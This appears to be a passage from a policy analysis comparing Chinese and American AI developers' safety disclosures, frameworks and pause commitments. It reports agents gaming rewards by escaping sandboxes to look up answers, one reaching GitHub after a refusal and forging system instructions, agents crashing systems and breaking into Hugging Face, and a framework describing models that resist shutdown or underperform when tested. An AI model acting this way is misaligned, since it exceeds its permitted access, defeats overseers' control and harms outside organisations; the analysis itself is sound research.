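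Similarly, a modern agent that is rewarded for producing the right answer to a programming task may look for the answer online instead of working it out, and it may have to leave its sandbox to do so. OpenAI said reward hacking was a main reason its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so reports of this behaviour are relevant to safety even when the agent was only cheating on a test.

The table shows what six Chinese developers have reported, according to Colville.

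| Developer | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A model that had been denied access to GitHub, a site for sharing code, reached it another way. It also tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems |
| Z.ai | Agents used network access available in their sandboxes to look for answers outside the test |
| Xiaomi | Agents did the same |
| Alibaba | Its Qwen3.8 model tried to leave the sandbox to get answers |
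| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training |
| MiniMax | Models gamed their rewards when writing mathematical proofs and in training for realistic chatbots |

DeepSeek's account is the most detailed and the most serious. An agent that finds a way round a refusal is more serious than one that uses a connection its developers left open. It is also quite similar to OpenAI's incident of 20 September, after which OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. DeepSeek reported its model's behaviour in a technical paper, but Colville doesn't mention whether the company paused anything as a result, which is one of the main things a foreign government would want to know.

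In June Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper, with the phrase "no silver bullet" in its title, about how to reward coding agents reliably. The team concluded that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" but an unavoidable result of training a model for a long time towards an imperfect goal. This is a frank admission from a company that sells coding models. It implies that customers should expect some reward hacking from Alibaba's future models, however carefully the company trains them.

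In late September Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that includes the Qwen team, published a comparison of Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tried most often to leave the sandbox to look for answers. Readers should be a little wary when a company reports that a competitor's model behaved worst, but Alibaba also reported attempts by its own. The researchers counted attempts without measuring whether they succeeded, so the results are some evidence of how inclined the models were to try, but they don't show whether the models could get out of a well-built sandbox.

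Moonshot and MiniMax left more out. Moonshot explained the crashes by saying that more capable agents "explore more aggressively", but did not mention whether its models tend to leave the sandbox to look for answers. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in August, in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to certain websites, the model went straight to GitHub. Moonshot may have seen this behaviour and not reported it, or the model may have had no chance to try it in Moonshot's own sandboxes. MiniMax has been candid about its models cheating on proofs but has published nothing on whether they try to escape their sandboxes.

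The companies probably write about reward hacking because it is an engineering problem. It spoils training, wastes computing time and makes test scores unreliable, so other engineers want to read about it. That would explain why a developer might describe an agent that crashed its servers in the same paper as its training methods, but not say whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Safety information in these papers may therefore be in the sections on training, not just those with "safety" in the heading.

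### Would the public hear about something worse?

None of the papers Colville read describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or attacked another organisation's systems. He adds that no outside evaluator has produced evidence of such a case.

Perhaps no agent has escaped. Chinese developers might have less capable agents, better sandboxes or more luck. An agent might also have escaped without anyone noticing, or a company might have noticed and not disclosed it. Readers can't tell from the papers, because developers choose what to put in them and usually write them to accompany a new model. An incident in March might not appear until the next launch, if at all.

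Colville concludes that the papers are valuable but are not a reliable system of incident reporting. He points out that China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to tell the public either, so he doesn't attribute the recent American disclosures to strict laws.

The disclosures weren't entirely voluntary, since Hugging Face had disclosed the July attack first. Colville argues that disclosure by victims is also less reliable in China, because a Chinese victim would be reporting to the authorities under the same system.

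That argument is weaker if the victim is abroad. An American or Australian company that discovered a break-in could announce it regardless of Chinese rules. The lack of any such announcement is some evidence that Chinese AI agents have not caused a major incident overseas, but only if the victim could trace the attack to a Chinese developer. Hugging Face could report that someone had attacked it, but the public learned whose agents were responsible only when OpenAI came forward. Outsiders are even less likely to learn about a failure that stayed inside a Chinese company.

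### Detailed engineering, few danger tests

Chinese developers publish a great deal about how they build their models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that they have gained trust by publishing their weights and architectures (the models' designs), even though this costs them revenue. In this respect, outsiders can learn more about many leading Chinese models than about GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

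Z.ai, for example, has explained the new "Loop Transformer" design of GLM-5.4, which came out in November 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). In a standard model, information passes through each layer once. In GLM-5.4, a group of layers runs several times, and each pass refines the previous result. This gives the model the effect of a deeper network without adding parameters. An engineer at another company could learn from this explanation and perhaps try the same approach, but a safety official would need test results to know whether the model is better at writing malicious software.

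Disclosures about training data are more mixed. DeepSeek says some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own base model may have learned from them indirectly. It denies deliberately adding text generated by OpenAI's models during the final stage of initial training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* finds that this disclosure clarifies how DeepSeek obtained V3's training data, but doesn't distinguish material the company collected itself from existing public datasets. For instance, the source of the e-books in the data is unclear.

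Chinese companies may become less open about their technology. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. Companies already have to register exports of those technologies while the list is in draft. ChinaTalk notes that exporting an AI model is harder to define than exporting a physical product. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, foreign readers could lose the chance to test the models themselves, as well as much of the information they now get from Chinese developers.

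Some safety results may reach the public through CAICT, the think tank behind the AIIA commitments. It invited companies to register their models for safety evaluations in June and July 2026, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). SemiAnalysis focused on documents released with models, so it could have missed results published this way. But a certificate may show only that a model passed, without the questions and scores readers would need to know what it passed.

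Of the three areas SemiAnalysis looked for, Chinese developers' own papers are probably most helpful on loss of control, because they report reward hacking. But most of these reports are anecdotes from training. They don't usually show how often a model tried to get around its restrictions, under what conditions, or whether it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic, by comparison, published a figure for how often Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its sandbox. Alibaba's September comparison is the closest Chinese equivalent among the papers Colville discusses.

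On cyberattacks, Z.ai listed some of what GLM-5.3 could find, but it included only successes, so nobody could use the list to work out how reliable the model was.

Readers get even less information about biology. A developer can test whether its model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, and SemiAnalysis would count the result. Results of this kind, including DeepSeek's jailbreak rate, show how often a model gives a forbidden answer, but not whether the answer would work. Finding that out requires a test of practical skill, such as the protocol troubleshooting in Shanghai AI Laboratory's first report. Skill test results matter most for open-weight models, because users can remove the models' refusals.

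## Why do Chinese companies publish less than the leading American ones?

The best available comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July. It covers five American companies, three Chinese ones and France's Mistral. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas.

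| Company | Country | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C | B- | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | US | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | D- |
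| Mistral | France | F | F | D- | F |

The index gives OpenAI an overall grade of C in its tables but C+ in one sentence. OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3, so C is probably right.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are far ahead on information sharing, and the other six companies are close together whatever their nationality. Z.ai and Alibaba got the same grade as xAI, and DeepSeek got the same grade as Mistral. Nationality therefore explains only part of the difference.

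All five American companies had published a safety framework, and neither Mistral nor any of the Chinese companies had. The framework grades obscure this difference because xAI's framework earned only a D, one step above Z.ai and Alibaba, which got some credit for signing pledges and having safety teams. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also gave low scores to the 12 published frameworks it assessed. The median was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%.

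Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness more broadly, scoring developers on what they disclose about their training data, computing power and effects on society. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026). Changes in the index's criteria and choice of companies may account for part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The two Chinese companies in the index, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored below the average but above xAI. The gap between them and OpenAI was much smaller than the gap between OpenAI and IBM.

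The leading American companies are more open about safety than about how they build their models. Fudan University notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters their main models have or how much data the models were trained on.

Neither index can explain why the Chinese companies publish less about safety. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. At least five explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

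### Laws that require publication, and laws that require filing

Perhaps American companies publish because the law makes them, while Chinese law makes companies report to the state instead.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety policies, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires independent audits.

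Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" must write a safety and security framework before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They give the full framework to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. In this respect the code is closer to a Chinese filing than to California's law. Mistral signed the code in 2025 and still had no public framework when evidence for the index was collected.

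Chinese companies have many legal duties too, which the Future of Life Institute summarises for its reviewers. Companies must register algorithms, pass security assessments before release, label AI-generated content and keep records of where their training data came from. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service or have it removed from app stores. Companies must also report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. China has since added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

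Compliance staff at Chinese companies therefore write mostly for officials. They have good reason to be careful, because a failed assessment can keep a product off the market, but the public sees little of what they write.

The timing suggests that law is not the full explanation. Anthropic says the framework it wrote for SB 53 largely evolved from practices it had followed since 2023, before California had any such law. All 12 developers on METR's list had published a framework before SB 53 took effect. They include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which had no obvious need to satisfy Californian regulators. All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments, so the pledge may have mattered more than the law, though it didn't lead the three Chinese signatories to publish frameworks.

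Law better explains what American companies have published since. The Future of Life Institute found that all five American companies in its index had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

### Do the foreign laws cover any Chinese company?

If a Chinese company had to obey one of these laws and published a framework for California but not for China, that would be strong evidence for the legal explanation.

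SB 53 doesn't exempt foreign companies. It requires developers to publish a framework if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance easily exceed the revenue threshold, so whether the requirement applies to them depends on how much computation they used to train their models.

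Outsiders can roughly estimate the computation used to train a model when its developer discloses enough about it. They usually multiply the number of parameters the model uses at each step by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at each step and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

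Newer Chinese models have probably used much more, but it is unclear whether any has passed 10²⁶. Alibaba had no published framework in June 2026, so either SB 53 didn't cover the company or the company wasn't complying. California might also struggle to enforce the law against a company that has no office in the United States and only posts its weights online.

The European Commission's first list of signatories to the EU code, from August 2025, included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Yet Meta has published a framework and Mistral hasn't, so a signature is a poor guide to what a company will publish. A Chinese company may have signed since. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a sufficiently powerful model in Europe, whether or not it has signed the code.

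### What China's Framework 3.0 asks of developers

China's government has its own safety framework, though it isn't a company policy like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. TC260, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body, released the framework's third version in three years on 14 September 2026. TC260 drafted it under the guidance of the internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

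TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and wider effects on society. American safety researchers would recognise many of these risks. The framework describes models that refuse to shut down, that do badly on purpose when they notice they are being tested, and that break out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It doesn't name a company, but the last example closely matches the case involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. The framework also calls for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

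The list of inherent risks also includes entries that would look out of place in an American company's framework, such as foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, also points to cognitive warfare, damage to cultural diversity and threats to national ideology.

The framework offers guidance for people who develop models and for those who build, run or use applications. Its practical advice has become more detailed with each version. Version 2.0 included ways to restore an earlier version of a model if something went wrong, checks on outside software tools, and watermarks on AI output, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 3.0 adds a long appendix on AI agents. OhmyNews compares the appendix's approach to personnel management.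 Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves high-risk actions, and the operator withdraws the agent's credentials when retiring it.

The new version of the Chinese framework also sorts risks into five grades, based on where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. American capability thresholds usually depend on what a model can do, regardless of how many people use it. A company could therefore follow the Chinese framework carefully without writing down what level of skill in biology or cyberattacks would make it withhold a model.

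The framework isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising companies. China's foreign ministry also called its contents recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

Calling a Chinese standard "voluntary" can be misleading, though. The Future of Life Institute explains that TC260's standards carry no penalties of their own, but regulators use them to judge whether companies have obeyed binding rules. For example, a company that ignores the 2025 standard for generative AI, with its 31 risks, may fail the security assessment that the law requires. Framework 3.0 is more general, and its recommendations would probably have to be written into more specific standards before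 they had this effect. Some binding rules may come soon, since China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters reporting.

For now, the framework gives Chinese developers a reason to manage more kinds of risk, but it doesn't legally require them to tell the public how they do so.

### Leaving severe risks to the government

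A second explanation is that Chinese companies think it is the government's job to decide how to handle severe risks. Unlike the legal explanation, this one also covers matters on which the law gives no instructions.

In conversations at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance and already consider the existing rules a burden (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. A company that takes its priorities from those regulators would work hardest on blocking forbidden content.

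Chinese companies also have a record of waiting for instructions from the state. Outlook India reports that in 2023 they delayed their chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules, then released several major products soon after the rules took effect. When CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, asked for details of their safety practices in 2025, 18 companies supplied them.

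Chinese companies may also publish less because they worry about how officials would react. A company that announced its own red line for biological weapons, for example, would be taking a public position on national security before the government had. Companies might be especially wary after Z.ai's list of software flaws disappeared from its website. This is a guess, because no company has publicly given it as a reason.

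The Future of Life Institute's report sharply criticizes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, in identical words, for leaving everything to government guidance. It says this amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

The charge has some force because, according to the same report, as of June 2026 China had no binding national rule that explicitly addressed severe risks from frontier AI or explained how to assess them. A company that relied on the government to say when a model was too good at biology therefore had no such rule to apply.

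But the charge does not apply equally to all three companies. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, which xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and the index credits it with some proactive safety research. Two months after the index's cutoff for evidence, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. No known regulation required the staged release, which also suggests that deference is not a complete explanation.

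Chinese industry insiders reject the idea that they should follow American practice at all. They say that companies are reducing the risks in their own way, that cultural context matters, and that nobody should judge them by Western standards, according to *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, a South China Morning Post story in The Star.

They have a point about the form safety work takes. A public framework suits a country where companies mostly govern themselves and want to reassure investors, critics and legislators. If a regulator can stop a release, a confidential assessment might protect the public better than a polished document on a company's website. The Future of Life Institute partly accepts this. It gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and suggested that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises because their government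 expects different things of them. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

The defence is less persuasive when it comes to weapons. Cultures differ on what speech is offensive, but instructions for growing a pathogen work the same way everywhere. Publishing a framework is not an exclusively Western practice either, since Naver and G42 have done it. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI also promised to publish one, so holding them to that standard does not impose a foreign one.

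The government's position is changing, which should make it easier to test whether companies publish less because they defer to it. In a May 2026 policy, the government named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, Outlook India reports. If companies are following the government's lead, they should soon say more about these risks, at least to officials. If they still say little in a year or two, deference will be a weaker explanation.

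### If anyone can download the model

Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so a developer might reasonably see little need to publish its own test results when anyone can run the tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested several of these models, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.

TC260 similarly says that the developer of a closed model alone designs its safeguards, under rules that outsiders can't see and struggle to audit. But it also lists the weaknesses of open models' safeguards.

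American companies with open models are the best evidence against this explanation. Meta published its framework in February 2025, when its main Llama models all had open weights. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models that August, it published a model card with them. It had also trained versions to be more dangerous in biology and cybersecurity, to find out how much harm someone else might do with the weights. Both companies evidently thought they still needed to explain the risks of models with open weights.

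Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. If open weights were the reason it publishes so little, it should publish fuller danger tests for the models that outsiders can't download. But the gap in danger tests that SemiAnalysis found extends to closed models too.

A tester with the weights can find out what a model does today, but not what result would have led the developer to cancel the release, or whether an agent escaped during training. Only the company can publish that. Open weights may reduce the harm to the public when a company doesn't publish some test results, but they don't explain why it has no published safety framework.

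### Fewer chips and weaker models

Testing an advanced model takes staff and computing power, and Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones. A company already short of chips would be reluctant to use them for extra monitoring like OpenAI's during Astra's development.

Chinese AI companies are short of both advanced chips and money. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Most of the Chinese companies' frontier training therefore still relies on advanced Nvidia-class hardware that they reach through partners outside China. The companies also earn little at home from text chatbots. According to Fudan University, private AI investment in the United States was more than 23 times China's in 2025, although this figure leaves out large Chinese government funds.

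Several people quoted by Graylin and colleagues argued that American chip controls make AI less safe, because developers with fewer resources are more likely to cut corners. That may be true, but they also want Washington to lift the controls, so they have an interest in saying it. The argument would be stronger if a company published the tests it ran and listed those it lacked the resources to run.

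A shortage of chips might explain missing test results, but not a missing safety framework, which a few people can write without training a model. Naver, G42, Cohere of Canada and the American start-up Magic each wrote one, though none of them was among the nine leading companies in the index. Alibaba is a far larger business than Magic. xAI has some of the world's largest computing clusters and still received a failing grade in the index.

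The other half of this explanation is that Chinese models might not yet be capable enough to need such tests, as may have been true of DeepSeek's V3.2. This argument was easier to make in 2024. Fudan University reports that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer. Users' preferences are a poor measure of dangerous ability, and models such as Mythos and GPT-6 Astra have since made large advances in cyberattack. But a developer can't know that its model is below a dangerous level without testing it or relying on someone else's tests. If the model is safe, publishing its low scores would help the company's reputation.

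A lack of resources would look like a better explanation if Chinese companies published more as they acquired more chips, and a worse one if Alibaba and ByteDance kept publishing as little as smaller and poorer companies.

### Is there less safety work to report?

The simplest explanation is that Chinese companies do less safety work. Some of the evidence comes from observers in China. Graylin's contacts said that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse received comparatively little attention, and that loss of control was largely absent from developers' priorities. According to Concordia AI, a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The think tank also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

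Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all got an F for risk assessment in the index. But those grades depend on what companies publish or tell the institute, so they can't prove that unpublished work doesn't exist.

The grades for current harms are more useful here because they rely partly on outside tests of the models. Z.ai and Alibaba got C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta and xAI. DeepSeek got a less encouraging D-. Reviewers said that Alibaba's test results were better than they had expected. Z.ai and Alibaba must be doing some competent safety work.

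Even these grades have limits. They also take account of incidents and military work, and Meta's record on child safety counted against it. The outside tests check things like whether models are honest and refuse harmful requests, but not whether they have dangerous skills.

There are signs that Chinese companies are doing more. In October 2026 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot's Kimi was curbing cyber offence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai also has some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing the risks of using its models internally. These examples are evidence that some companies are working on safety, but they don't show how much of that work concerns severe risks.

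Chinese companies probably do less than Anthropic or OpenAI to test their models for risks from biological weapons and loss of control. The people who talk to them say so, and Chinese regulators have only recently begun to ask about these risks. The size of the gap is unknown, and it probably varies a good deal between companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek.

The best explanation for the missing frameworks is that Chinese companies defer to the state, since frameworks take little work to write and the companies have answered when a state body asked for information. The missing test results are harder to explain, because a company that was short of resources and a company that hadn't run the tests would both publish nothing. Chinese regulators could find out which it is by asking companies for their results on biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. If a company took six months to answer rather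 than a week, it probably hadn't run the tests before it was asked.

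## What can Chinese readers learn from American documents?

Chinese readers can be fairly confident about which dangers the leading American companies test for, because the published evidence would be hard to invent. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in detail, and outside groups such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute have tested some of the same models.

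Readers get a rougher idea of what the models can do. A company may exaggerate to impress customers, or play down a danger to avoid extra safeguards, so a comparison of two models on the same test is more trustworthy than a claim that either is dangerous or safe. Sometimes the company itself doesn't know how dangerous a model is. Anthropic admits that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish.

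American companies also list their safeguards but say less about how well they work. One reason to believe Anthropic's descriptions is that many of its own staff would read a false one and could notice the error. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), at least 200 employees see the complete text of each Risk Report. Until July, the company had promised to show the complete text to all staff with regular security clearance, so this check is weaker than it was. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

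A reader in Beijing needs the least trust to accept admissions of failure, such as OpenAI's that it had not monitored every training run.

### Checking a closed model from outside

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so Chinese researchers can check some American results. But with a closed model they can only send requests to the company's service and study the answers. If a tester asks Claude Fable for help with a cyberattack and gets nothing useful, the model may lack the ability, Anthropic may have trained it to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the answer. Anthropic can find out which by testing the model without its filters, but an outside tester can't.

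A working attack is much more informative than a failed one, because it shows that the model has the ability and that the safeguards failed. Outsiders can therefore disprove a claim that a closed model is safe more easily than they can confirm it. They also struggle to confirm that a model is dangerous. For example, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, but it restricts access to the abilities that outsiders would need to test to confirm this.

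Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to check. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, the company's Risk Reports cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that it poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. That category must include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic gave itself 30 days to publish something about such a model after deciding that it qualifies, and that decision could come well after staff begin using the model.

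Anthropic can also redact a Risk Report to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or to comply with national security restrictions. It must commission an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions are so extensive that readers couldn't judge the report's conclusions. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and may criticise it publicly, but they can't reveal confidential or national security information. Chinese readers who don't trust Anthropic would have to rely on reviewers it selected.

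Chinese readers also can't see what the companies tell government testers. The American government runs some of its tests in classified settings, so a company might not be free to publish the results even if it wanted to.

### How the promises to pause became conditional

A promise to stop training or deploying dangerous models would matter most to Beijing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that this commitment had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It then divided its policy into plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations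 that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion of the change on the forum LessWrong, commenters disagreed about how firm the original idea was. They argued over a promise to delay AI development "if needed", which appeared in an earlier explanation of if-then commitments. One conceded that the wording was not an explicit promise to pause unilaterally, but thought it would be odd to read it as meaning "unless other groups are not also delaying".

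Anthropic replaced the general promise with three narrower ones, which depend on what it knows about its competitors:

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model like its own | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
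| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

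The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if automation has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. A model dangerous only because it could help design a biological weapon would not meet this definition. Anthropic says it will maintain its existing biological safeguards regardless of what others do, but it doesn't promise to stop training such a model.

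None of the three promises covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably the situation that worries both governments most. If Anthropic went ahead in such a race because others were already creating similar risks, it would have to publish its comparison with those competitors. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would also have to approve the Risk Report. In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances, and in the July text it says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It calls the April change a clarification, since it had always been free to pause.

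Anthropic doesn't mention China in these promises, but a Chinese company with a sufficiently advanced model would presumably count as a competitor. Publication matters because Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only if it has "strong evidence" that they are careful. If a company in Hangzhou had excellent safeguards but described them only to the Chinese regulator, Anthropic would lack that evidence and the promise would not apply, so the effect could be the same as if the company were careless. The evidence doesn't have to be public, though, so the two governments could arrange for companies to exchange it privately.

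OpenAI made its own promises conditional in a different way. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
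- keep its own safeguards more protective, presumably than the other developer's.

OpenAI has a duty to apply safeguards, but a competitor that releases a dangerous model without them can give it a reason to relax its own. A Chinese developer could avoid giving OpenAI that reason by not releasing such a model. Anthropic has no general duty to delay, but it can have a reason to accept one if a competitor is careful or far behind. To influence Anthropic by being careful, a Chinese developer would have to apply safeguards and also show convincingly what they were.

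Google DeepMind and Meta have also taken other developers into account in their frameworks. In the February 2025 version of its framework, which it has since revised, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar protections. Meta's condition is less obvious because it is part of its "uniquely enable" threshold, so Meta could take a competitor's model into account without announcing that it had relaxed anything.

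### Is the condition an excuse or an invitation?

These companies may have found a respectable way to avoid stopping, or they may have openly told their rivals the conditions under which they would stop.

Anthropic justifies its condition by arguing that the total risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if the careful company had kept going. Anthropic said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of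 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

Anthropic also says that the strictest safeguards may be beyond any single company. It cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights from the world's most capable hackers. RAND concluded that this level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it says it chose to admit the problem instead.

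But every company can make the same argument. If Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all wait for strong evidence that the others are careful, none of them will stop. Each company also decides for itself whether its condition applies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information and have to use its best judgment. Anthropic can also change its conditions. It has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and it promises only to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. A Chinese company could spend months meeting a condition and then find that Anthropic had changed it without advance notice.

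OpenAI's critics also had doubts unrelated to the clause about competitors. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Such haste would give OpenAI more reason to use the exception in the clause about competitors.

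Whether the invitation is sincere depends on what a company would do if its competitors stopped. Suppose, with invented scores, that a company values a pause by everyone at 4, a race in which nobody pauses at 2, and pausing alone at 0. If it values racing ahead while its rival pauses at 3, it does better by pausing when it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. A credible promise from a Chinese company could then change its decision. But if it values racing ahead alone at 5, it does better by racing whatever the rival does. It would then have no reason to keep a promise to pause unless someone could punish it for breaking its word.

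Anthropic promises to slow down when it has a clear lead, which is when it could profit most from racing ahead. If Anthropic means it, it is more like the company that scores racing alone at 3. But the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, so a Chinese developer that catches up would release Anthropic from it.

The companies' conduct in 2026 is more encouraging than their wording. OpenAI paused some of its training during the work on Astra, and Anthropic chose in November to delay its next model, though their competitors had not agreed to stop. These delays show that a company with a conditional policy can still act alone. But they lasted weeks, and some followed embarrassing incidents, so they don't show that either company would accept a pause long enough to lose its position.

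### What a company's promise says about Washington

Anthropic can promise not to train a model, but the American government might not leave that decision to the company. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Lawyers could dispute whether this power extends to training a model or removing its safeguards, but a cautious planner in Beijing would allow for the possibility that it does.

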